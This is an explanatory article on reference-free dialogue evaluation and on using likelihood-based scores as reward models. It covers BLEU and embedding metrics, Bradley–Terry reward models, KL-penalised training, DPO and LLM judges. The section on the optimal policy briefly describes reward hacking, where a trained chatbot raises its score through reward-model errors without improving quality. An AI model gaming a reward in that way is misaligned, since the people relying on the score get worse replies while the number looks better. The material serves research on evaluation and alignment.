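# Reference-free dialogue evaluation and likelihood scores as reward models

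## What are a dialogue score and a reward model?

Reference-free dialogue evaluation grades a chatbot's replies automatically, without a reference answer to compare them to. A program takes the conversation so far and the chatbot's next reply, and returns a score. Some of these programs compute the score from the probabilities a language model assigns to pieces of text, so nobody has to collect ratings first. Many of the methods date from around 2020, when researchers wanted a quick way to compare chatbots during development and could afford human raters only for the final test.

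A reward model also takes in a conversation and a reply and returns a number, but developers fit it to thousands of human choices between replies and then use it to train a chatbot to produce replies that get a high number. Those choices are expensive to collect, which is a reason to ask whether a score computed from probabilities could be used instead. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) lists rewards for reinforcement learning among the existing uses of such scores, along with picking the best of several candidate outputs and filtering training data.

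Most of the work concerns open-domain dialogue, which is conversation with no fixed task or topic. One can check whether a chatbot booked a table, but small talk has no such outcome to check. The context is the conversation before the system's turn, the reply is what the system says next, and a reference is a human-written reply to the same context. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) define a metric as a function of all three, and call it reference-free if it needs only the context and the reply. In the formulas below, $x$ is the context and $y$ is the reply.

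### How a language model scores a text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given everything before. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Products of many small numbers are awkward, so people take logarithms and add. The sum is the log-likelihood.

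Suppose the context is "I passed my driving test" and the reply is "Good for you", which is three tokens. The model gives "Good" a probability of 0.2, then "for" 0.5, then "you" 0.8. The product is 0.08, and the log-likelihood is −1.61 − 0.69 − 0.22 ≈ −2.53 (using natural logarithms; a real system would also count a token that marks the end of the reply). If the last word is instead "nothing", with a probability of 0.001, the log-likelihood falls to −9.21. "Good for nothing" is normal English, but it is an unlikely reply to someone who has just passed a test, and the log-likelihood is lower because each token's probability is conditional on the context.

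Summing log-probabilities tends to favor short replies, because no token's log-probability is above zero and so an extra token can never raise the sum. A twenty-token reply in which every token has probability 0.8 gets −4.46, worse than "Good for you", even though each of its tokens is at least as probable as the most probable token in the short reply. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the order, giving −0.22 per token for the long reply and −0.84 for the short one. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, is the exponential of minus this average, so lower is better. The long reply has a perplexity of 1.25 and the short one 2.32. Anyone who reports "the likelihood" of a reply has therefore chosen either the sum or the average, and that choice can change which reply scores higher.

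A reply with a high log-likelihood is not necessarily a good one. Developers first train a language model to give high probability to a huge body of existing text. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call the result an objective mismatch, because capturing the statistics of language is a different goal from serving a user, and the training does not ensure that a model which meets the first will meet the second.

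### How to test a score against people

The standard test of a dialogue score is to have people rate some replies, compute the score for the same replies, and measure how well the scores and ratings correlate. The two most common measures are Pearson's and Spearman's correlation coefficients, which both run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no correlation. Pearson's is the covariance of scores and ratings divided by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches 1 only if the scores plotted against the ratings lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree.

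The difference matters for log-likelihoods, which tend to have a few very low values. If people rate four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the replies score −40, −12, −11 and −10, Spearman's coefficient is 1 because the ratings and scores put the replies in the same order. Pearson's is 0.81 because −40 is so far below the other scores that the points don't fall on a straight line.

The level at which the correlation is computed matters even more. Each data point is a single reply at turn level, a whole conversation at dialogue level, and a chatbot at system level, with its scores and ratings averaged over everything it said. Averaging removes a lot of noise, so system-level correlations can be much higher than the others. Yeh and colleagues report an example from 2,200 conversations between real users and chatbots. FlowScore, a metric that tracks how information flows through a dialogue, had a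 Pearson correlation of 0.147 with human ratings of single conversations and 0.907 with the average ratings of the systems. It was a decent guide to which chatbot was better but nearly useless for deciding whether a given conversation had gone well.

System-level correlations also rest on very few data points, one per system. With only two systems, and ignoring ties, the correlation is 1 if the score ranks them correctly and −1 if it doesn't, so a score that ranked them at random would get a perfect correlation half the time. On one dataset with replies from two systems, Yeh and colleagues report a system-level correlation of 1 for BLEU and −1 for METEOR, although both metrics count word overlap with a reference.

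Pairwise accuracy uses preferences instead of ratings. People see two replies to the same context and say which is better, and the accuracy is the share of pairs in which the score ranks the preferred reply higher. Random guessing gets 50%. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) evaluates one score by pairwise accuracy on eight datasets, Pearson correlation on four others, and a system-level correlation across 30 language models.

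The tests can disagree even without noise. For example, if a score adds ten points to every reply in conversations about football, its turn-level correlation across a mixed dataset will fall, but its pairwise accuracy will not change because both replies in a pair get the same ten points. Pairwise accuracy is more relevant for a score meant to train a chatbot, as the mathematics below shows.

People do not fully agree with each other, so these figures should not be compared with perfect agreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the researchers picked the same text out of four about 60% of the time, where chance is 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of the items in one task and 46% in another.

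### From preferences to a reward

Ziegler and colleagues were early to apply the now standard method to large pretrained language models. In early trials, people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so the researchers asked them to choose among outputs instead. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a model to continue stories in a given style, and the researchers used 60,000 for summaries.

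To turn choices into numbers one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It supposes that each reply has a hidden quality $r$, and that the probability of preferring one reply depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. The formula treats disagreement between people as noise around a single scale of quality. That is a strong simplification, though Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judges that it often works well.

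The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the reply that people preferred and $y_l$ is the other reply. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred reply two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower, which leads to a larger correction.

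Predicted preferences depend only on differences in reward, so the data cannot determine its absolute level. Adding any amount that depends only on the context, such as the ten football points, leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

### Training with a KL penalty

The language model that learns to reply is called the policy, written $\pi$. Training it simply to maximise the reward would be risky, because the reward model has only seen replies of the kind that the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces. The training objective therefore charges for distance from the starting model:

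$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after Kullback and Leibler. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on style, the human labellers judged only the style of a text, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic.

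This objective has an exact solution. Fix the context and drop it from the notation. Writing the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator does not sum to one over all replies, so divide it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and call the resulting distribution $\pi^*$. The right-hand side becomes

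$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is at most zero, and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The new policy is proportional to the starting model times exp(reward/β). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces this result through control theory and statistical physics, and remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

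A smaller β makes the reward change the probabilities more. Suppose only two replies are possible, a dull one with probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a good one with probability 0.1 and reward 1. With β = 1, the good reply's probability rises to 0.23. With β = 0.25, it rises to 0.86. The second reply's probability would rise just as much if it weren't actually good and the reward model gave it a reward of 1 by mistake. This makes reward hacking possible, meaning a rise in the score without a rise in quality. A reply that the starting model would never produce stays at zero probability whatever its reward. The ten football points also cancel, since they multiply the numerator and $Z$ by the same factor. A reward model can therefore be ideal for training but useless for comparing replies from different conversations.

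In practice, nobody can compute $Z$ because it is a sum over every possible reply, so developers use reinforcement learning to approach the optimum. The policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy. The formula describes the optimal policy, which a finite training run may not reach.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reward replaced by the implicit reward, $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which comes from rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ to give $r$.

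### Four quantities called "likelihood"

The implicit reward is built from likelihoods, as are several scores that otherwise have little in common with it. Papers often call all of them "likelihood" without further explanation. Every language model has learnt from human text, so the third column of the table counts only human text that someone has to supply specially.

| Quantity | What it conditions on | Human-written text needed? | Preference labels needed? |
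|---|---|---|---|
| Reply likelihood: $\log p(y \mid x)$ | The context | No | No |
| Log-ratio of the reply under two models: $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ | The context, in both models | No reference | Yes, if DPO produced the trained model |
| Follow-up likelihood: $\log p(f \mid x, y)$, where $f$ is a next remark such as "That makes no sense!" | The context and the reply | A short list of remarks, reusable for every conversation | No |
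| Likelihood of a human-written reply: $\log p(g \mid x)$, where $g$ is the reference | The context | Yes, one reference for each context | No |

In the first two rows, the model computes the probability of the system's reply. In the third row, the reply is on the other side of the bar, so the model takes it as given and computes the probability of what somebody might say next.

The fourth quantity is the one that ordinary supervised training maximises. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) formulate that training as raising the average log-probability of expert answers given their prompts. This quantity doesn't include the system's own reply, so it is the same whatever the system said. To grade the system's text, one would have to place it before the expert answer and see whether that answer becomes more probable.

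## Why does comparing a reply with a reference fail in dialogue?

Many different replies can be good in the same conversation, and a reference is only one of them. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with two friends planning their evening. One suggests a film, and the reference reply is a refusal: "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are natural, but the chatbot's gets a BLEU score of zero.

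### Counting shared words

BLEU comes from machine translation, where two good translations of the same sentence usually share many words. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference (a repeated n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs there). Then

$$\text{BLEU-}N = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}, \qquad B = \min\big(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\big)$$

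where $c$ is the number of words in the reply and $r$ the number in the reference. The factor $B$, the brevity penalty, stops a system from scoring well with a very short reply that happens to match.

The chatbot's reply has nine words and none of them occurs in the refusal, so $p_1 = 0$ and BLEU is zero for every $N$. A bad reply, "Let's do something that I hate", has six words and all of them occur in the reference, so $p_1 = 1$. Three of its five two-word sequences also occur there ("let's do", "do something" and "I hate"), so $p_2 = 0.6$. The brevity penalty is $e^{1-9/6} \approx 0.61$, so BLEU-2 is about 0.47. BLEU-4 is zero even for this reply, because no four-word sequence matches. Most implementations therefore add smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small numbers.

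METEOR and ROUGE-L are similar to BLEU but a little less strict. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. But there is little here for either metric to match.

### Comparing meanings

An obvious fix is to compare meanings instead of words. A word embedding gives each word a vector, and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "film" is close to "movie". Liu and colleagues tested three such metrics. Embedding average takes the mean of the word vectors in each text and computes the cosine of the angle between the two means. Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. Vector extrema keeps the most extreme value in each dimension, which gives unusual words more influence.

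These metrics would help if the reference were "Sure, I'd love to see a movie." But the reference is a refusal and the reply is an acceptance, so even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would give the reply a low score.

The metrics also ignore the context, so they can give a bad reply a high score. In one Twitter conversation from the study, a user says they have never felt so sad. The reference offers to listen and ends with "youre welcome". The scored reply was "i know, i 'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!" People rated it badly, but the embedding metrics scored it highly, probably because the reply and the reference both repeat "i" and the words "happy" and "welcome" have similar vectors.

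### The 2016 study

To measure how often such errors happen, Liu and colleagues compared the metrics with human ratings on casual chat from Twitter and on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with technical problems. From each dataset they took 20 contexts, with five replies per context: a random line from elsewhere in the data, a reply from each of three systems, and a reply written by a person. Two of the systems, TF-IDF and the Dual Encoder, picked an existing line from the corpus, while the third, a neural network called HRED, composed its own. Twenty-five volunteers from the researchers' computer science department scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it was. The researchers excluded two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest.

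On Twitter, BLEU-2 did best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.36, and the embedding metrics got between 0.21 and 0.23. On Ubuntu, BLEU-2 fell to 0.04 and no metric's correlation was statistically significant. When the researchers split the raters at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets. (They also report a Pearson correlation of 1.0 between the groups, which looks like a slip, since a perfect straight line would make Spearman's coefficient 1 as well.)

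Averaging over a dozen people removes a lot of individual disagreement, so 0.95 is much higher than the agreement between two single raters would be. But a metric is meant to predict the average rating, and none of these came close to 0.95.

The study had only 100 replies per dataset, so the 95% confidence interval around BLEU-2's correlation of 0.36 is roughly 0.17 to 0.52. The true uncertainty is probably larger because five replies share each context. This is too little data to tell which metric is best on Twitter, but the gap between all the metrics and the raters is far too big to be noise.

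Even the 0.36 seems to depend partly on punctuation and very common words such as "the". When the researchers removed them, BLEU-2's correlation on Twitter fell to 0.20. Length also affected the scores. BLEU-1 averaged 0.17 for replies within about six words of the reference's length and 0.10, about 40% lower, for the others, yet people rated the two groups almost the same, 2.66 and 2.57.

These correlations are turn-level, so BLEU could still rank whole systems well, as FlowScore does. On Ubuntu, embedding average had a correlation of −0.14 with human ratings, so HRED's large lead on that metric, 0.58 against 0.13 for a simpler neural network, is not good evidence that its replies were better. The error margins of 0.003 show only that repeating the measurement would give about the same scores.

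### Adding more references

In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) addressed the problem of having only one reference by collecting more for DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. In their example, a caller reports a break-in to an emergency operator. The reference reply is "When was this break-in?", but the operator could just as well ask whether anyone is hurt or say that help is on the way.

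They paid crowd workers to write four more replies to each of 6,740 contexts, which made five references per context with the original. In a check on 100 contexts, other workers rated 92% of the new replies as appropriate or very appropriate, against 95% of the originals. A system's reply then gets its similarity to the closest reference:

$$\text{score}(y) = \max_{g \in G} \; d(y, g)$$

where $G$ is the set of references and $d$ is any of the metrics above. Taking the maximum makes sense because a good reply only has to resemble one good reply, not all of them.

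The researchers collected human ratings for 500 replies, five to each of 100 contexts. All eleven metrics they tried correlated better with the ratings with five references. The table gives Spearman correlations from both studies.

| Metric | Twitter, 1 reference | Ubuntu, 1 reference | DailyDialog, 1 reference | DailyDialog, 5 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.358 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.208 |
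| METEOR | 0.189 | 0.063 | 0.106 | 0.225 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.124 | 0.054 | 0.072 | 0.220 |
| Embedding average | 0.226 | −0.139 | 0.030 | 0.125 |
| Greedy matching | 0.212 | 0.053 | 0.131 | 0.237 |
| Vector extrema | 0.210 | 0.092 | 0.192 | 0.279 |

The extra references also corrected the ranking of human replies. With one reference, human replies had a lower average BLEU-2 than those of three of the four systems, but with several references they scored 0.164, against 0.106 for the best system. Some of that increase may be an artefact, since the human replies came from the new set and one worker wrote all four new replies to a context, perhaps with similar phrasing.

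Still, the best correlation in the last column is only 0.28. Gupta and colleagues found that the gains were steep up to three to five references and levelled off at around eight, and they concluded that four to eight references are enough to cover the space of replies. I don't think the plateau can show that, because if the references covered the good replies and the metric could detect a match, the correlation should level off near the agreement between people, not around 0.3.

 

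It is hard to cover the good replies with references because there are so many. Suppose a context allows 100 equally common kinds of good reply, and a metric counts a reply as good only if one of the references is of the same kind. Five references of different kinds then cover 5% of the good replies. The number of good replies also varies between contexts. Gupta and colleagues contrast "Would you like to dance?", which has few natural answers, with "What did you do yesterday?", which has very many. Adding references also raises the scores of all replies, including dull ones that would fit almost anywhere.

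### What a reference can tell the scorer

A reference does contain information, and a scorer without one can use only what it already knows. This matters most for questions with a correct answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade answers, did badly on questions they could not answer themselves. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed better with human annotators when it had high-quality references than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written references.

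A judge can also write its own reference before grading, but this adds no outside knowledge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that doing so helps when the judge's reference is right and hurts when it is wrong, because the judge then marks down correct answers that differ from its reference.

For small talk, the reference can serve as a point of comparison instead of the only right answer. *RADE* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to read the context, a reference and the reply, and to predict ratings for both the reference and the reply. A reply can therefore differ completely from the reference and still get the higher rating. On three dialogue datasets, the model's ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.57, 0.85 and 0.47 with human ratings, compared with 0.20, 0.04 and 0.04 for BLEU-2. Much of that gain came from a last stage of training on human ratings of the same kinds of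 conversation. Before that stage, the correlations were 0.49, 0.60 and 0.39, only slightly above those of the best reference-free metric on each dataset.

The largest recent test is *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026). They used 11 open models as judges on five datasets of human preferences, with references from GPT-4o. Average pairwise accuracy was 79.1% with a reference and 73.7% with a similar prompt without one. The judges needed instructions on how to use the reference, since older prompts that just included one reached 74.0% and 74.8%. Weak judges gained most, with Llama 3 8B rising from 72.3% to 77.5% and Llama 3.1 70B from 85.6% to 85.9%.

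The result is less impressive on MT-Bench, which is the closest to dialogue because it consists of multi-turn conversations. The judges reached 76.7% with a reference, but an older prompt without one reached 76.5%. We would expect such a small gap given the one-to-many problem, although MT-Bench conversations are mostly requests for help and not small talk.

A reference is also useless if the judge ignores it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against whatever reference they got. With randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is about chance. It often rejected answers that matched the reference because they contradicted its own belief. The problem nearly vanished when the replacement agreed with that belief.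 This weakens the case for references, because a reference is most useful when the judge's own belief is wrong. But GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset, so the weakness may matter less for newer judges.

### Similarity to a reference as a reward

A score that compares replies with a reference can also serve as a training signal. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU works surprisingly well for training models to follow instructions, despite its poor record above. On 889 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, BLEU with five references from strong models scored the answer that people preferred higher 74.2% of the time. Two good reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6%, and always picking the longer answer gave 65.1%. The quality of the references mattered a lot. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU's accuracy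 was 60.9%.

They then trained models with BLEU as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 when trained with a reward model and 40.0 after ordinary fine-tuning on the references. BLEU training also nearly matched reward-model training on creative tasks, scoring 66.7 against 67.2.

BLEU did much better than in 2016 partly because the answers are longer and often contain particular facts and formatting that any good answer would share. Good answers to a question about the world population in 2000, for example, will contain "6.1 billion". The test also changed. The 2016 correlations pooled replies from different contexts, and BLEU scores are higher in contexts where the wording is predictable. That doesn't affect pairwise accuracy, which compares replies to the same context. Nobody in these studies repeated the test on small talk,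 where good replies may have no such content in common.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reference Answers*, used BERTScore, which compares tokens through vectors that depend on the surrounding text. Their method, RefAlign, finds the most similar token in the reply for each token of the reference and averages these similarities to get $S(y, g)$. The reward is

$$R(y, g) = \left(1 + \frac{1}{C + |y|}\right) S(y, g)$$

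where $|y|$ is the reply's length in tokens and $C$ is a constant. The model writes two replies to each prompt, and training makes the one with the higher reward more probable. There is no reward model and no KL penalty.

On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4, RefAlign raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate from 17.1% to 31.5%, while DPO reached 26.8%. With Llama 3 8B, DPO did better, reaching 40.3% to RefAlign's 38.9%. The comparison isn't quite even, because RefAlign's references came from a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. But fine-tuning Mistral and Llama 3 8B directly on those references gave only 21.0% and 32.5%, respectively, so the reward added something beyond imitation.

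RefAlign also made Mistral's answers longer, from 1,518 to 2,379 characters on average. This may be because $S$ falls when the reply leaves out something in the reference but not when it adds something, so a longer reply has more chances to match. The factor at the front of the formula is meant to counter this, but with $C = 40$ it adds only 0.7% to the reward of a 100-token reply and 0.2% to that of a 400-token one.

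Shi, Liu and colleagues compared several training signals. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on references from DeepSeek-V3, then had it write five answers to each prompt, and used each signal to choose the best and worst answers for DPO.

| Signal for choosing the answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning on references only) | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| ROUGE similarity to the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 |
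| BERTScore similarity to the reference | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| LLM judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| LLM judge with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| Trained reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.9 | 58.6 |

Here similarity does much worse than the reward model, which is hard to reconcile with the BLEU result. The model may have already learnt to imitate the references, so rewarding similarity to them improved it less. The LLM judge with a reference matched the reward model without new human preferences. The judge was the same Llama model that was being trained.

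References for such training are cheap if a stronger model can write them. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 60,000 for about $40. References for a long conversation are harder to prepare because each context includes the chatbot's earlier replies. Once training changes those replies, the conversation changes too, and the old references no longer fit. Rewards based on the likelihood of a reference have the same problem.

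## Is a probable reply a good reply?

The simplest reference-free score is the reply's log-likelihood, $\log p(y \mid x)$, summed or averaged over its tokens. Using it to judge quality assumes that a model trained on human conversations gives high probability to what a person would say, and that this is usually sensible.

### Short replies and stock replies

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a neural network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and listed its most probable replies to simple questions. For "What are you doing?", the reply "I don't know." had an average log-probability of −0.86 per token, and "Nothing." had −1.06. If each word, contraction and full stop is one token, the first reply has five tokens ("do" and "n't" count separately) and the second has two, so their sums are −4.30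 and −2.12. "I don't know." therefore has the higher average, but "Nothing." has the higher sum because it is shorter. "I'm talking to you." scores below both replies on either measure, with an average of −1.10 and a sum of −6.60.

For "What is your name?", "I don't know." had a log-likelihood of −0.91 per token, higher than the −1.58 for "My name is John." Both replies have five tokens, so summing instead of averaging also ranks the wrong reply higher. For "How old are you?", "I'm fine." also scored higher than "Twenty-five." (−1.06 versus −1.64).

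A stock reply can be more probable than any good reply because of the one-to-many problem, in which many good replies share the probability. Suppose 90% of people asked their name give it, with 1,000 names equally common, and 1% say "I don't know". Each name then has a probability of 0.09%, so "I don't know" is about eleven times as probable as any one name. Stock replies also fit almost any question, so they are very common in the training data. Four stock sentences, such as "I don't know what you are talking about", made up 32% of the network's replies to lines from film scripts.

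Averaged scores also depend on length. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) computed perplexity with GPT-2 on 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Short passages tended to have much higher perplexity than long ones, although all were well written. Two sentences about Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188 on their own but 61 when joined. Short passages probably score worse because the first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict. The effect may be weaker for replies in a conversation, since the model already has the earlier turns as context.

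Repetition lowers perplexity too. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last five tokens of each passage three more times, perplexity rose in fewer than 1% of the passages. Newer models have the same weakness. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) measured the perplexity of altered model outputs with Llama 3.1 8B but set the results aside, because incoherent text could score well if it was very repetitive.

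### Quality rises with likelihood, then falls

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how human ratings change over the whole range of likelihoods. They gave GPT-2 the first 20 words of a news article and had it write 30 more tokens. Crowd workers rated 100 continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58, or −1.9 per token, and fell after that. Zhang and colleagues call this fall the likelihood trap. Length can't explain it, because all the continuations were equally long.

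One of their prompts is about a company that changed its phone menu to push callers towards email. A continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 is a jumble of names and broken email addresses. One at −86 is a reasonable complaint about the company. One at −23 finishes the sentence and then copies the prompt word for word. Copying scores highly because, when a sentence starts to repeat, the model can assign a very high probability to the rest of it.

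Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary GPT-2 samples were above the turning point, so for typical outputs, a higher likelihood is usually a good sign. The trap matters more when a method searches for the most probable text, as training on this score would.

Discarding the most probable texts didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues built a sampler that favoured probable texts but discarded any with a log-likelihood above −58, and raters liked its output less than that of any other method in the study. One reason may be that the right cutoff depends on the prompt, since this cutoff removed nearly half of the samples for some prompts.

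Likelihood also doesn't account for some of what the raters noticed. In another test, the raters compared pairs of texts with the same total likelihood. One text was sampled directly from the model, and the other at a lower temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable at each step. The raters clearly preferred the lower-temperature text.

This is good evidence that the relationship between likelihood and quality is nonlinear, but weaker evidence about chatbots. The texts were continuations of news articles, not replies to another speaker, and the raters agreed only a little (a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

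### Why the most probable text is unusual

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a log-probability of −36. Any particular sequence with 70 heads has a log-probability of −61, which makes it about 100 billion times less probable. Yet the tosses will almost certainly give about 70 heads rather than 100, because so many sequences have about 70. Ordinary text similarly contains some surprising words, so a text without any is atypical in the same way as 100 heads.

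Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) hypothesized in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that people find a text natural when its information is close to the language model's entropy. A text's information is its negative log-probability, and the model's entropy is the average information of texts drawn from it. Text with much more information than that is hard to follow, and text with much less is boring.

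In a test of this, stories and news summaries from several generation methods each got ratings from five people. Texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher than those outside that range. Most of the worst-rated stories had too little information, meaning they were too probable. The same pattern held when information was measured per token.

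If this is right, a better score would penalise replies according to how far their information content is above or below the entropy. It would still be a crude guide to quality, because most random samples from a model contain roughly the right amount of information, yet Zhang and colleagues found that pure random sampling produced the worst text of the standard methods.

### Tests with newer models

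In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Llama 2 7B trained with a reward model. They compared each text's reward with its log-probability under the model before that training. Across 50,000 texts, the Spearman correlation was 0.38, so more probable texts tended to get higher rewards.

The relationship reversed when they averaged over large collections of text, each generated with one of 25 sampling settings. The Pearson correlation between average log-probability and average reward was then −0.93. The formula for the best policy suggests why such a reversal is possible. Taking logarithms gives

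$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

If two replies to the same context are equally probable after training, the one that was less probable before must have the higher reward. Likelihood could therefore be a fair guide to which text is better but a bad one for choosing between sampling settings. The −0.93 is less precise than it looks because the averages come from resampling only 25 sets of texts. Quality was measured by a reward model's score, without human ratings.

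*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used human votes on pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena. It grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies and compared how often people and LLM judges chose each one. Most of the judges, including Llama 3.1, favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. Checking a likelihood score against an LLM judge instead of people will therefore tend to make the score look better than it is.

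How predictable a reply is also depends on the model scoring it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that replies from the scoring model's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, while replies from other families averaged −1.38. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25. Ranking chatbots by reply likelihood would therefore give a large advantage to models from the same family as the scoring model.

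*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that human preference data also favours familiar text. Some of the agreement between likelihood and human choices may therefore come from people's preference for predictable text rather than from any real difference in quality. None of these studies plots Zhang and colleagues' curve using human ratings of a current chatbot's replies, so the turning point for such replies is unknown.

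### Subtracting the reply's general probability

A stock reply is probable after any context, so an obvious repair is to subtract its probability without one. Li and colleagues did this with a quantity called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

PMI is zero if the context doesn't change the reply's probability, and positive if the context makes the reply more probable. Li and colleagues put a weight $\lambda$ on the second term, so that $\lambda = 0$ gives the plain likelihood and $\lambda = 1$ gives PMI.

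The table below uses "What is your name?" again. The likelihoods of the first two replies come from Li and colleagues' network and are summed over five tokens. About 0.45% of the sentences in their film data contain "I don't know", so we use $\log 0.0045 = -5.40$ as its log-probability without context. For "My name is John", we assume a frequency of one sentence in 200,000, which gives −12.21. The numbers for the third reply are invented.

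| Reply | $\log p(y \mid x)$ | $\log p(y)$ | PMI ($\lambda = 1$) | Score with $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | −4.55 | −5.40 | 0.85 | −1.31 |
| My name is John. | −7.90 | −12.21 | 4.31 | −0.57 |
| Name my John is. | −25.00 | −31.00 | 6.00 | −6.40 |

The subtraction reverses the order of the first two replies. The question makes "I don't know" only 2.3 times as probable as usual, but it makes "My name is John" 74 times as probable.

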